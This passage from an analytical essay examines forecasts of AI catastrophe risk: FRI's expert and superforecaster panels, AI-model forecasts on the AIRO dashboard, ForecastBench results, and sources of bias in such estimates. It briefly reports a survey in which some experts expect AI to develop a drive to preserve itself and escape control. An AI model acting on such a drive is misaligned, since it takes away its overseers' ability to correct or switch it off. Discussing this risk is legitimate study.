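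FRI corrects for this by weighting the answers, as opinion pollsters do. Restoring the original proportions on these two traits alone would require a weight of 0.5 for each answer from someone with effective altruist ties and 2.25 for each answer from someone at a leading lab. Murphy and colleagues report that weighting did not change their main results.

That is reassuring about the traits FRI measured. But if the few lab employees who answered the survey think differently from their colleagues, giving their answers more than double weight makes the error worse. FRI's definition of effective altruist ties also includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk, so the correction gives less weight to the people who have studied the danger most. This could remove a bias or discard expertise, depending on who is right about the danger.

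Recruiting experts from several fields better addresses selection bias. If people go into AI research because they already believe AI is powerful, that belief should affect economists' forecasts less. If money sways forecasts, those of people with AI salaries should differ from the rest. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups of experts, and these were rarely statistically significant. This is decent evidence that a person's profession doesn't determine their forecast. However, the questions in those survey waves were about AI's progress and effects, and economists who agree to answer monthly surveys about AI may be unusually interested in it.

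The panel gives up depth for breadth. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question, whereas participants in the 2023 study spent weeks on one subject. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and FRI adds prizes for good written reasoning and for accurate forecasts, which it scores with a proper scoring rule. The accuracy prizes can do little to encourage accurate forecasts about 2050.

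The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) still chooses the questions, and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2023 study, also helps fund LEAP. But some outsiders do have influence. Narayanan, who argues that governments shouldn't rely on probabilities of AI extinction, is a co-author of the LEAP paper. FRI also revised its account of one result after critics found a mistake, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panelists to predict the panel's own later verdict on AI progress, which isn't quite the same as asking what they expect to happen.

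Like other forecasters, a broader panel of experts underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but AI passed that level in 2026. The panel also gave AI only a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

### Superforecasters and experts converged without a debate

FRI repeated a first-wave question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

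The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between them roughly halved, from 0.36 points to 0.17. Among everyone who answered in 2026, the two groups were closer still. Superforecasters gave AI a 34% chance of reaching level 8 and a 23% chance of reaching level 9, and experts gave 35% and 24%.

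On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, their median date is 2047, and the experts' is 2050. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the experts expect this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, though the definition was different.

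FRI didn't put these people on teams or ask them to persuade one another. They could see the panel's earlier results, so some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts' average. But that wouldn't explain why the experts also moved up, away from the superforecasters. A more likely cause is nine months of news about AI, which also seems to explain most of the movement in the 2023 study.

The shift was modest. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point, but 11% lowered theirs by as much, so the average understates how much individual ratings moved. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

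Silver's scale measures how important a technology is, regardless of whether its effects are good or bad. An AI that cured most diseases and an AI that killed most people could both be at level 10. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Forecasters can therefore agree that AI will matter as much as electricity and still disagree widely about catastrophe.

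### The panel's estimates of catastrophe

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The experts' median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters were the most pessimistic group, with a median of 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. But an AI error that brought down one airliner would meet this threshold, so their estimate is very weak evidence about the chance that hundreds of millions of people will die.

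Comparing the 5% with the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022 can't show whether experts have become less worried. Both forecasts used the same threshold of 10% of humanity in five years, but the 12% came from a few dozen specialists who had volunteered to spend months discussing existential risk, and the 5% came from a broader panel that includes economists and policy staff. To find out whether opinion has changed, FRI would have to ask the same people again, as it did in Wave 8.

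The 2023 numbers are even less comparable, because an existential catastrophe is much less likely than the Wave 9 event, the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Anyone who gave the first a 20% chance should normally give the second at least 20%. The panel's 5% is lower than the concerned group's 20% because FRI had picked that group for its high estimates, and the skeptics' 0.12% is low because FRI had picked them for their low ones.

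FRI also asked the panel for estimates that assumed either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' estimate for 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Panelists on both sides agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity had died.

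### A risk forecast from four AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It runs every week, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The software can answer far more questions than a human panel because human forecasters get tired.

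According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute uses the four models with the highest scores on a general index of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline forecast is the median of their four forecasts. The table compares the forecasts of 10 September with the LEAP experts' medians for a similar question.

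| Catastrophe caused by AI | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no assumption | Experts, rapid progress | AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are higher than the experts', even when the experts assume rapid progress. The models also give a 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with the experts' 10%.

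The models disagreed in a way the median doesn't show. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median was about 6%, so the middle two forecasts must add up to about 12%. Since neither can be above 7.5%, both must be at least about 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore well above the human experts' 2%, and Opus 5 was slightly below it.

AIRO also produces conditional forecasts, in which each model predicts the top score on Epoch AI's index six months ahead and then estimates the risk if progress is faster or slower. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

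The forecasters will keep changing, and when a new model enters the top four, the headline number can move even if the risk itself hasn't changed. Wave 8 avoided this problem by comparing the same 264 people. FRI could do something similar by running old models alongside their replacements for a while, and it already publishes each model's forecasts separately.

### How good AI forecasters are

The main reason to take AIRO seriously is that AI has become good at forecasting ordinary events. FRI measures this with ForecastBench, which scores the probabilities AI systems give for future events as the outcomes become known. Half of the score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and temperatures, and half from "market questions", which FRI takes from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

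In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of AI models. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

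"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the test couldn't detect a difference. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system but about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so there is a fair chance that superforecasters are still slightly better.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. Its main complaint, made in *Not So Fast*, is that FRI last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty to compare the two groups. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that they do better in teams. FRI acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

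The company also objects that some of the market questions, which are supposed to test judgment about unusual events, favor systems with good access to data. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

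FRI had also called superforecasters the group "most bullish" about AI forecasting, because in an earlier LEAP wave their median prediction was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that many of those who named an early date thought such a result wouldn't mean much. One pointed out that FRI tests several systems every two weeks, so one would eventually pass by luck.

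Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because its customers could switch to a cheaper AI. Most of its criticisms are still fair, but its complaint about old human forecasts doesn't apply to Metaculus's tests, in which teams of professional forecasters and AI systems predict the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. In summer 2026, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a lead of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

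Some people who doubted AI forecasters have changed their minds. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers them close, and discloses that he has worked with an AI forecasting company.

### Whose opinions the models repeat

Good Judgment's most important objection for AIRO concerns forecasters copying market prices. When FRI's test gave GPT-4.5 the current market price for each question, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Copying a good price can make a forecast accurate, but it adds no information. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that clearly beat the price it was given. The superforecasters' median was among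 those that failed, so the result counts against the humans too.

AI forecasters have no reliable market price to copy for the risk of extinction, but they do have many published opinions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of estimates from 1,321 AI researchers who had earlier answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

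The models' agreement is more likely due to learning from the same texts than to skill at weighing the evidence. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments and may suggest a consensus that humans don't have. If campaigners write more about AI risk than people with little interest in it, the campaigners' estimates will be overrepresented in what the models learn. AIRO's models do their own research, but a web search for the probability of an AI catastrophe leads to many of the same authors.

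Shared sources also limit what FRI gains by using four models. If each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Averaging four forecasts with independent errors (ρ = 0) cuts the typical error, the square root of the variance, by half. If ρ is 0.8, averaging four cuts the error by only 8%, and even a thousand models would cut it by less than 11%. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of extinction, but it is unlikely to be small for models trained on so much of the same text.

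A model has no salary or reputation to protect, which removes the most obvious motive for strategic reporting, but its developer has a stake in what it reports. All four of AIRO's original models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose warnings about AI some critics regard as self-serving. Either company could train its models, deliberately or not, to sound more or less worried, and FRI would have trouble detecting this.

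In Kauk's data, models from Chinese companies gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones. Their odds were about 1.25 times as high, which would raise a 10% estimate to roughly 12%. So a developer's country makes little difference, but this is a weak test of whether the developer matters, and it can't reveal a bias that all developers share. More expensive models also gave higher estimates, about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom. They are usually more capable, so this might reflect better reasoning, or just different training.

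### Where AI forecasters are weakest

Skill on ForecastBench may not carry over to AIRO's questions. According to Alexander, FRI found around November 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected the systems to improve gradually, but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. AIRO relies on conditional forecasting to estimate how faster AI progress changes risk and to make its preliminary forecasts for different policies.

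Policymakers usually want to know what a policy would cause, which is harder still. FRI is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can check a causal forecast directly by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and seeing what happens, which is impossible with a law on AI.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes for quantities that grow at an increasing rate but might suddenly change course, as in epidemics and financial bubbles. AI progress may well behave like this, and FRI picks AIRO's models for being the most capable. However, the finding concerns quantities that change over time, so it may not apply to a single yes-or-no question about catastrophe.

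Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, including the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. If AIRO's models still do this, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe are probably too low, because those estimates are higher for scenarios with faster progress. Repeating the views of worried authors would make the estimates too high. Kauk suggests measuring this second effect by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and seeing whether its answer changes. To test AIRO's models this way, FRI would also have to block those estimates from the models' web searches.

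## Which kinds of source bias these designs remove

A broader panel or a set of AI models also has biases, so changing the forecasters can't remove all the bias. Debate and scoring also have to be judged by how they affect each of the five channels of bias: strategic reporting, motivated reasoning, selection, shared assumptions and the organiser's choices.

### Strategic reporting

The evidence is most encouraging for this kind of bias. Small payments cut partisan answers by about half in the experiments on American voters. In *Do you really believe that?*, about 15% of Republicans strongly rejected the claim that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial makeup and its crime rate. When the researchers paid the same participants for accurate estimates of real data, no such extreme groups appeared. Some of the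 denials probably expressed loyalty rather than belief, though agreeing with a claim and estimating a number are different tasks.

However, payment did little to reduce bias in FRI's best-known forecasts. The 2022 tournament didn't reward people's own long-run forecasts, and the 2023 study paid participants by the hour. Anonymity was the main safeguard. Rosenberg and colleagues published the 2023 forecasts under aliases such as "Blake" and "Riley", so no outsider could reward a participant for giving a low or high number.

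The participants also seemed sincere. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, though they gained nothing by it. The skeptics gave a median probability of 7.6% (the concerned group gave 35%) that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or push average well-being below 4 out of 10. People who wanted to make AI look safe would be unlikely to volunteer a number as high as 7.6%.

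An alias can't make anyone's public statements more honest. An executive could put the risk at 2% in a study and still say 20% in public, or the reverse. Comparing the two numbers would measure strategic reporting directly, but executives would have to agree to take part.

### Motivated reasoning

The most relevant experiment is about politics. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, describes how Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes randomly assigned people to either a forecasting tournament lasting several months or a control group. One question was whether President Trump would announce within 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters had moderated their views on several areas of policy and were less inclined to think the other side was full of extremists.

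It is unclear how much they moderated, because neither Harford nor a short summary from Good Judgment gives an effect size. The summary describes a two-year tournament and attributes the result to participants who "actively engaged" in forecasting. If the researchers compared only active forecasters with the control group, random assignment would not fully protect the comparison from bias, since the most dogmatic people may have lost interest first.

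Harford argues that forecasting exposes gaps in what people know. People who try to explain how a flush toilet works soon find that they can't, and those who try to explain a health law tend to become more moderate about it. The paper's abstract, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), compares tournaments with other ways of making people humbler, such as having them answer to an audience whose views they can't guess.

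The effect may not carry over to AI risk. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent four months explaining their forecasts in writing, yet their estimates of extinction risk barely converged. Political forecasters can learn within weeks or months that they were wrong about a trade deal, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 that soon. Participants in the 2023 study also knew which side they were arguing with, so they could easily guess their audience's views.

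A tournament that moderates forecasters' estimates can make them less accurate. Pulling skeptics towards the middle makes their forecasts worse if the true risk is close to 0.12%, and pulling the concerned group towards the middle makes theirs worse if the risk is 20% or more.

### Selection

FRI chose the 2023 participants for their opposing views, which is a sensible way to set up an argument. But the size of the gap between their estimates therefore depends on how FRI recruited them, and the study can't show how views are distributed among informed people.

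The two sides were also recruited differently. FRI picked the skeptics from its own 2022 tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy recommended or approved the domain experts on the concerned side, though FRI also searched more widely, including at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and also funds work on AI safety, so its staff helped pick the people who would defend a view on which some of its grants depend.

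As a funder of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy was well placed to know who could make the case for it. But people who worry about AI for reasons its staff find unconvincing were less likely to get an invitation.

Nobody with a stake in low estimates, such as an AI company or investor, nominated the skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The study therefore set people who work on AI risk against people who forecast as a pastime or a profession. It did not test the estimates of people who profit from the technology, which a fairer test of partisan estimates would include. The later expert panel does include industry staff, but few of those FRI invited responded.

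### Shared assumptions

Debate with an opponent can expose a group's assumptions, but it probably doesn't weaken them, because people trust opponents less than their own side. Learning that three of five named alignment researchers had halved their risk estimates would have been worth 2.43% as much as certain knowledge to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median skeptic. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. The skeptic Gus wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me." Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity".

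One person can reasonably treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but this works less well when everyone in a group does it. If each member waits for the others to change their minds first, the group can ignore good evidence for a long time. Once a few do change their minds, the rest may follow without having seen anything new.

*Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare* (Chen, 2023), an undergraduate thesis that Tetlock co-supervised, reports a small experiment on how agreement among teammates affects forecasters. Members of the public forecast trends in climate, the economy and war, then saw forecasts and reasons that were attributed to five teammates but that Chen had adapted from experts' answers. Participants whose teammates all thought alike changed their own forecasts more often than those whose teammates disagreed with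 one another, but they were no more accurate. People seem to find agreement persuasive whether or not it is warranted. The 2022 tournament may have encouraged this by having participants talk to their own side first.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a broader survey of these assumptions among AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and they thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself and may escape control.

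Beliefs may occur together because people learn them as a set from their circle, or because they follow from a single assumption. For example, anyone who thinks AI will never have goals has little reason to expect it to resist being switched off. A correlation between beliefs therefore isn't evidence of conformity on its own.

Field's own explanation is that many of the experts were unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. About 63% knew instrumental convergence only by name or not at all, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

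An experiment within the survey didn't support the idea that more reading would change minds. Field randomly gave each expert one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people got past that stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The 2023 skeptics are stronger evidence against the idea, because they read and argued for far longer and didn't change their views much either.

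The survey also shows how few people can stand in for a whole community. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

### The organiser's choices

The 2023 definition of an existential catastrophe required AI to have caused it. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI technology developed after 2022. Half of the panel would work on global health and half on long-run risks. Researchers from the same foundation would also decide whether AI deserved credit for solving a famous mathematics problem. The panel couldn't meet after human extinction, but forecasters still had to guess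 what it would decide.

Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that almost any disaster short of an asteroid strike would involve it, including a nuclear war that AI had made more likely. Partly for that reason, Blake gave a 1.5% chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity within five years, but only a 0.2% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe. The difference in definition alone made the first figure seven and a half times the second. A campaign group could accurately quote the higher figure and an AI company the lower one.

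Adversarial collaboration can reduce the organiser's influence if the opponents control the design, as Hertwig and Kahneman did when each proposed his own version of the Linda experiment. FRI gave participants some control, but its staff decided which of their cruxes became questions. Each side could instead write its own definition of catastrophe, and everyone could forecast the probability of catastrophe under both definitions.

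The skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points, which suggests that reading lists don't easily change estimates, so the one-sided reading list is less worrying. The effect of funding is harder to judge, because nobody has run the same study with a sponsor from the other side.

### What persistent disagreement can show

It's tempting to conclude from the 2023 results that at least one side was being unreasonable. There is a theorem that seems to support this. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they meet three conditions:

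1. They start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence.
2. They update by Bayes' rule.
3. Their current estimates are common knowledge. Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Carol and Dan don't need to share their evidence to reach the same estimate. Suppose they have the same prior, and it's common knowledge that Carol's estimate of an event's probability is a and Dan's is b. Let K stand for everything that is common knowledge between them. Carol also has private information, but her estimate must be a whichever of the possibilities consistent with K she has observed, because otherwise Dan couldn't be sure of it. The probability of the event given K alone is an average over those possibilities, so it must also be a. The same argument applied to Dan shows that this probability is b. Because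 they share a prior, there is only one probability given K, so a = b.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson used this result in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). People disagree constantly, even when they know each other's opinions well, and Cowen and Hanson concluded that most people aren't the truth-seekers they claim to be and mostly overrate their own judgment. They also rejected different priors as an excuse, because someone whose starting assumptions come only from genes or upbringing has no obvious reason to trust them over an opponent's.

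The participants in the 2023 study came fairly close to meeting the third condition, since they knew roughly what the other side believed and could restate its arguments. On Cowen and Hanson's view, a final gap between 0.12% and 20% means that somebody was reasoning badly, but the gap doesn't show who. The groups would have failed to converge if the concerned participants were attached to their life's work, if the skeptics were attached to their reputation for calm, or if both were true. The result is about equally likely under each explanation, so it is little evidence for one over the others.

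The groups' continued disagreement is also consistent with honesty on both sides. Philosophers and economists dispute whether rationality requires everyone to share a prior, and these two groups clearly started from different ones, one based on the slow pace of most change and the other on the species that humans wiped out. The theorem also assumes that people can work out everything that follows from what they know, which real people can't. Two honest people who have spent years thinking through different arguments may need more than eight weeks to catch up with each other.

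In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, then compared AI optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

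That is mildly hopeful, because evidence can change a forecast more easily than a moral value. But it doesn't rule out bias. Koçak and colleagues studied only what the guests said, and a person with a stake in the answer can present a biased view as a forecast.

### The missing control group

The 2023 study had no control group, which makes even the little movement it found hard to interpret. Rosenberg and colleagues don't list the missing control group among the study's limitations.

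People whom a researcher picks for extreme views also tend to drift inwards without any persuasion. An extreme answer is often partly a matter of mood or a passing news story, and the next answer is usually closer to the average. If m is the average in the wider population and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, then

expected second answer = m + r × (first answer − m).

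As an invented example, suppose the wider group of AI researchers averages 8%, the recruits average 25%, and the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8. The recruits' second answers should then average 21.6% even if nobody talks to them, which would account for about two thirds of the fall from 25% to 20%.

In this case the drift is probably smaller. FRI picked the skeptics on their 2022 forecasts and then asked for new ones in April 2023, so most of the drift should have happened before the debate began. It may partly explain why the skeptics' opening forecasts ran as high as 3% when all had been below 1% in 2022, though the new definition was also slightly broader. A shock that fades slowly is a bigger concern. If GPT-4's release in March had left people unusually alarmed in April, many would have calmed down by June even without hearing the skeptics' arguments.

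### A study that could detect source bias

An organiser could deal with both problems by recruiting people with the full range of views and randomly assigning them to debate people who disagree with them, talk with people who agree, or do neither. News and drift would affect all three groups alike, so any difference in how far their forecasts moved would come from the discussion. The study would have to be much larger than FRI's. With 11 people per group, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, each group would need about 63 people. Chen's experiment, with 518 participants, shows that random assignment on this scale is feasible, at least for short online tasks.

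Random assignment would show whether debate changes minds, but not whether people judge arguments by who makes them. To test that, the organiser could collect written rationales from both sides, remove the names, and ask readers to rate them. Each rationale would be labelled as a superforecaster's for some readers, chosen at random, and as a safety researcher's for the others. Any gap in the ratings would measure how much the stated source affects readers' judgement of the same argument.

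The third part is the most direct, and the most awkward for participants. Before anyone forecasts, the organiser would record what each person stands to gain or lose: salary, shares, grants, public statements they'd have to retract, and how many of their friends work in the field. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between such a stake and the forecasts would take about 190 people, and FRI's panel already has 339 experts.

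A correlation between people's stakes and their forecasts wouldn't prove that the stakes caused the forecasts, since people who think AI is dangerous look for jobs in AI safety. Following people as their stakes change would help. For example, many grant programmes turn down some applicants who score almost as well as the ones they fund. If the two groups gave similar estimates before the decision and only the winners' estimates rose afterwards, the money or the job would be the most likely reason.

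If a safety grant turned out to double the odds a person gives to catastrophe, a reader could roughly correct a grantee's 20% estimate by halving its odds, which gives about 11%. This would correct only for the bias that comes from the grant, and not for assumptions that grantees and volunteers with no money at stake can both absorb from the same friends.

### Why averaging the two sides doesn't settle it

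Without such a study, the obvious compromise is to average the two sides' final medians of 0.12% and 20%, but different ways of averaging them give very different answers.

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Average of the two probabilities | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the two odds | 1.7% |
| Median of all 22 participants | 2.2% |
| Pooled evidence, shared prior of 0.1% | 23% |
| Pooled evidence, shared prior of 1% | 2.9% |
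| Pooled evidence, shared prior of 10% | 0.27% |

The odds are 0.0012/0.9988 and 0.20/0.80. Their product is about 0.0003, so their geometric mean is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

The choice of average determines which side's bias affects the result more. If the concerned group exaggerated its estimate from 20% to 50%, the ordinary average would rise from 10% to 25%, while the geometric mean would only double, to 3.4%. If the skeptics understated the risk by a factor of 100, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.17%.

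The median of all 22 estimates falls between the skeptics' highest, 2%, and the concerned participants' lowest, 2.4%. This is only because FRI recruited 11 people for each side. With 13 skeptics and nine concerned participants, the median would have fallen within the skeptics' range.

The last three rows treat the groups as two honest people with a common prior and independent evidence. Their combined odds are the product of their separate odds, divided by the prior odds. This method is the closest to Aumann's theorem, but its answer depends on the prior, which the two groups can't agree on. If both started at 0.1%, the skeptics have learned almost nothing and the concerned group has found strong evidence of danger, so the answer is close to the concerned group's figure. If both started at 10%, the skeptics have found strong evidence of safety.

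### What an opponent's estimate is worth

Someone who trusts neither side can still use the skeptics' median estimate of 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. Courts give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's own interest, and a high estimate of AI risk is similarly more credible when it comes from someone who doubts the danger. The skeptics had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so a reader who suspects that the concerned group's 20% is advocacy can discard it and start from 0.12%.

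The skeptics' 0.12% estimate of the chance of extinction is far from a Pascal's mugging. It is about 12 trillion times the one in 10 quadrillion chance that Pascal gives the mugger in Bostrom's story. With roughly 8 billion people alive, it amounts to about 10 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Several skeptics themselves concluded that a risk of this size warrants concern, including one who described the danger as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes".

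The argument most like Pascal's wager also came mainly from the skeptics. When FRI asked both groups for the best reasons to worry, the skeptics were much more likely to say that extremely dangerous scenarios call for great caution even if they're improbable. The concerned participants relied instead on claims that, if true, would make a catastrophe fairly likely, such as how hard it is to align AI and how quickly it is improving.

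The 0.12% figure is the median of 11 people's estimates, not a true minimum. One of the 11 ended at one in a million, and LeCun has put the risk at effectively zero, according to Field. The figure may also depend on how FRI asked, since the public's median fell by a factor of about 600,000 when FRI changed the question's format.

The skeptics' 0.12% estimate doesn't justify any particular request for money, because a donor needs to know the chance that the donation will change the outcome. If a research programme removed a hundredth of that risk, the chance would be about 1 in 83,000, which would still matter a great deal with 8 billion lives at stake. If it removed only a billionth, the chance would be about 1 in 830 billion, and the comparison with the mugger would start to look fair. FRI didn't ask the skeptics how much any programme or law would reduce the risk, so a campaigner who cites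 their estimate still has to make the case for that reduction.
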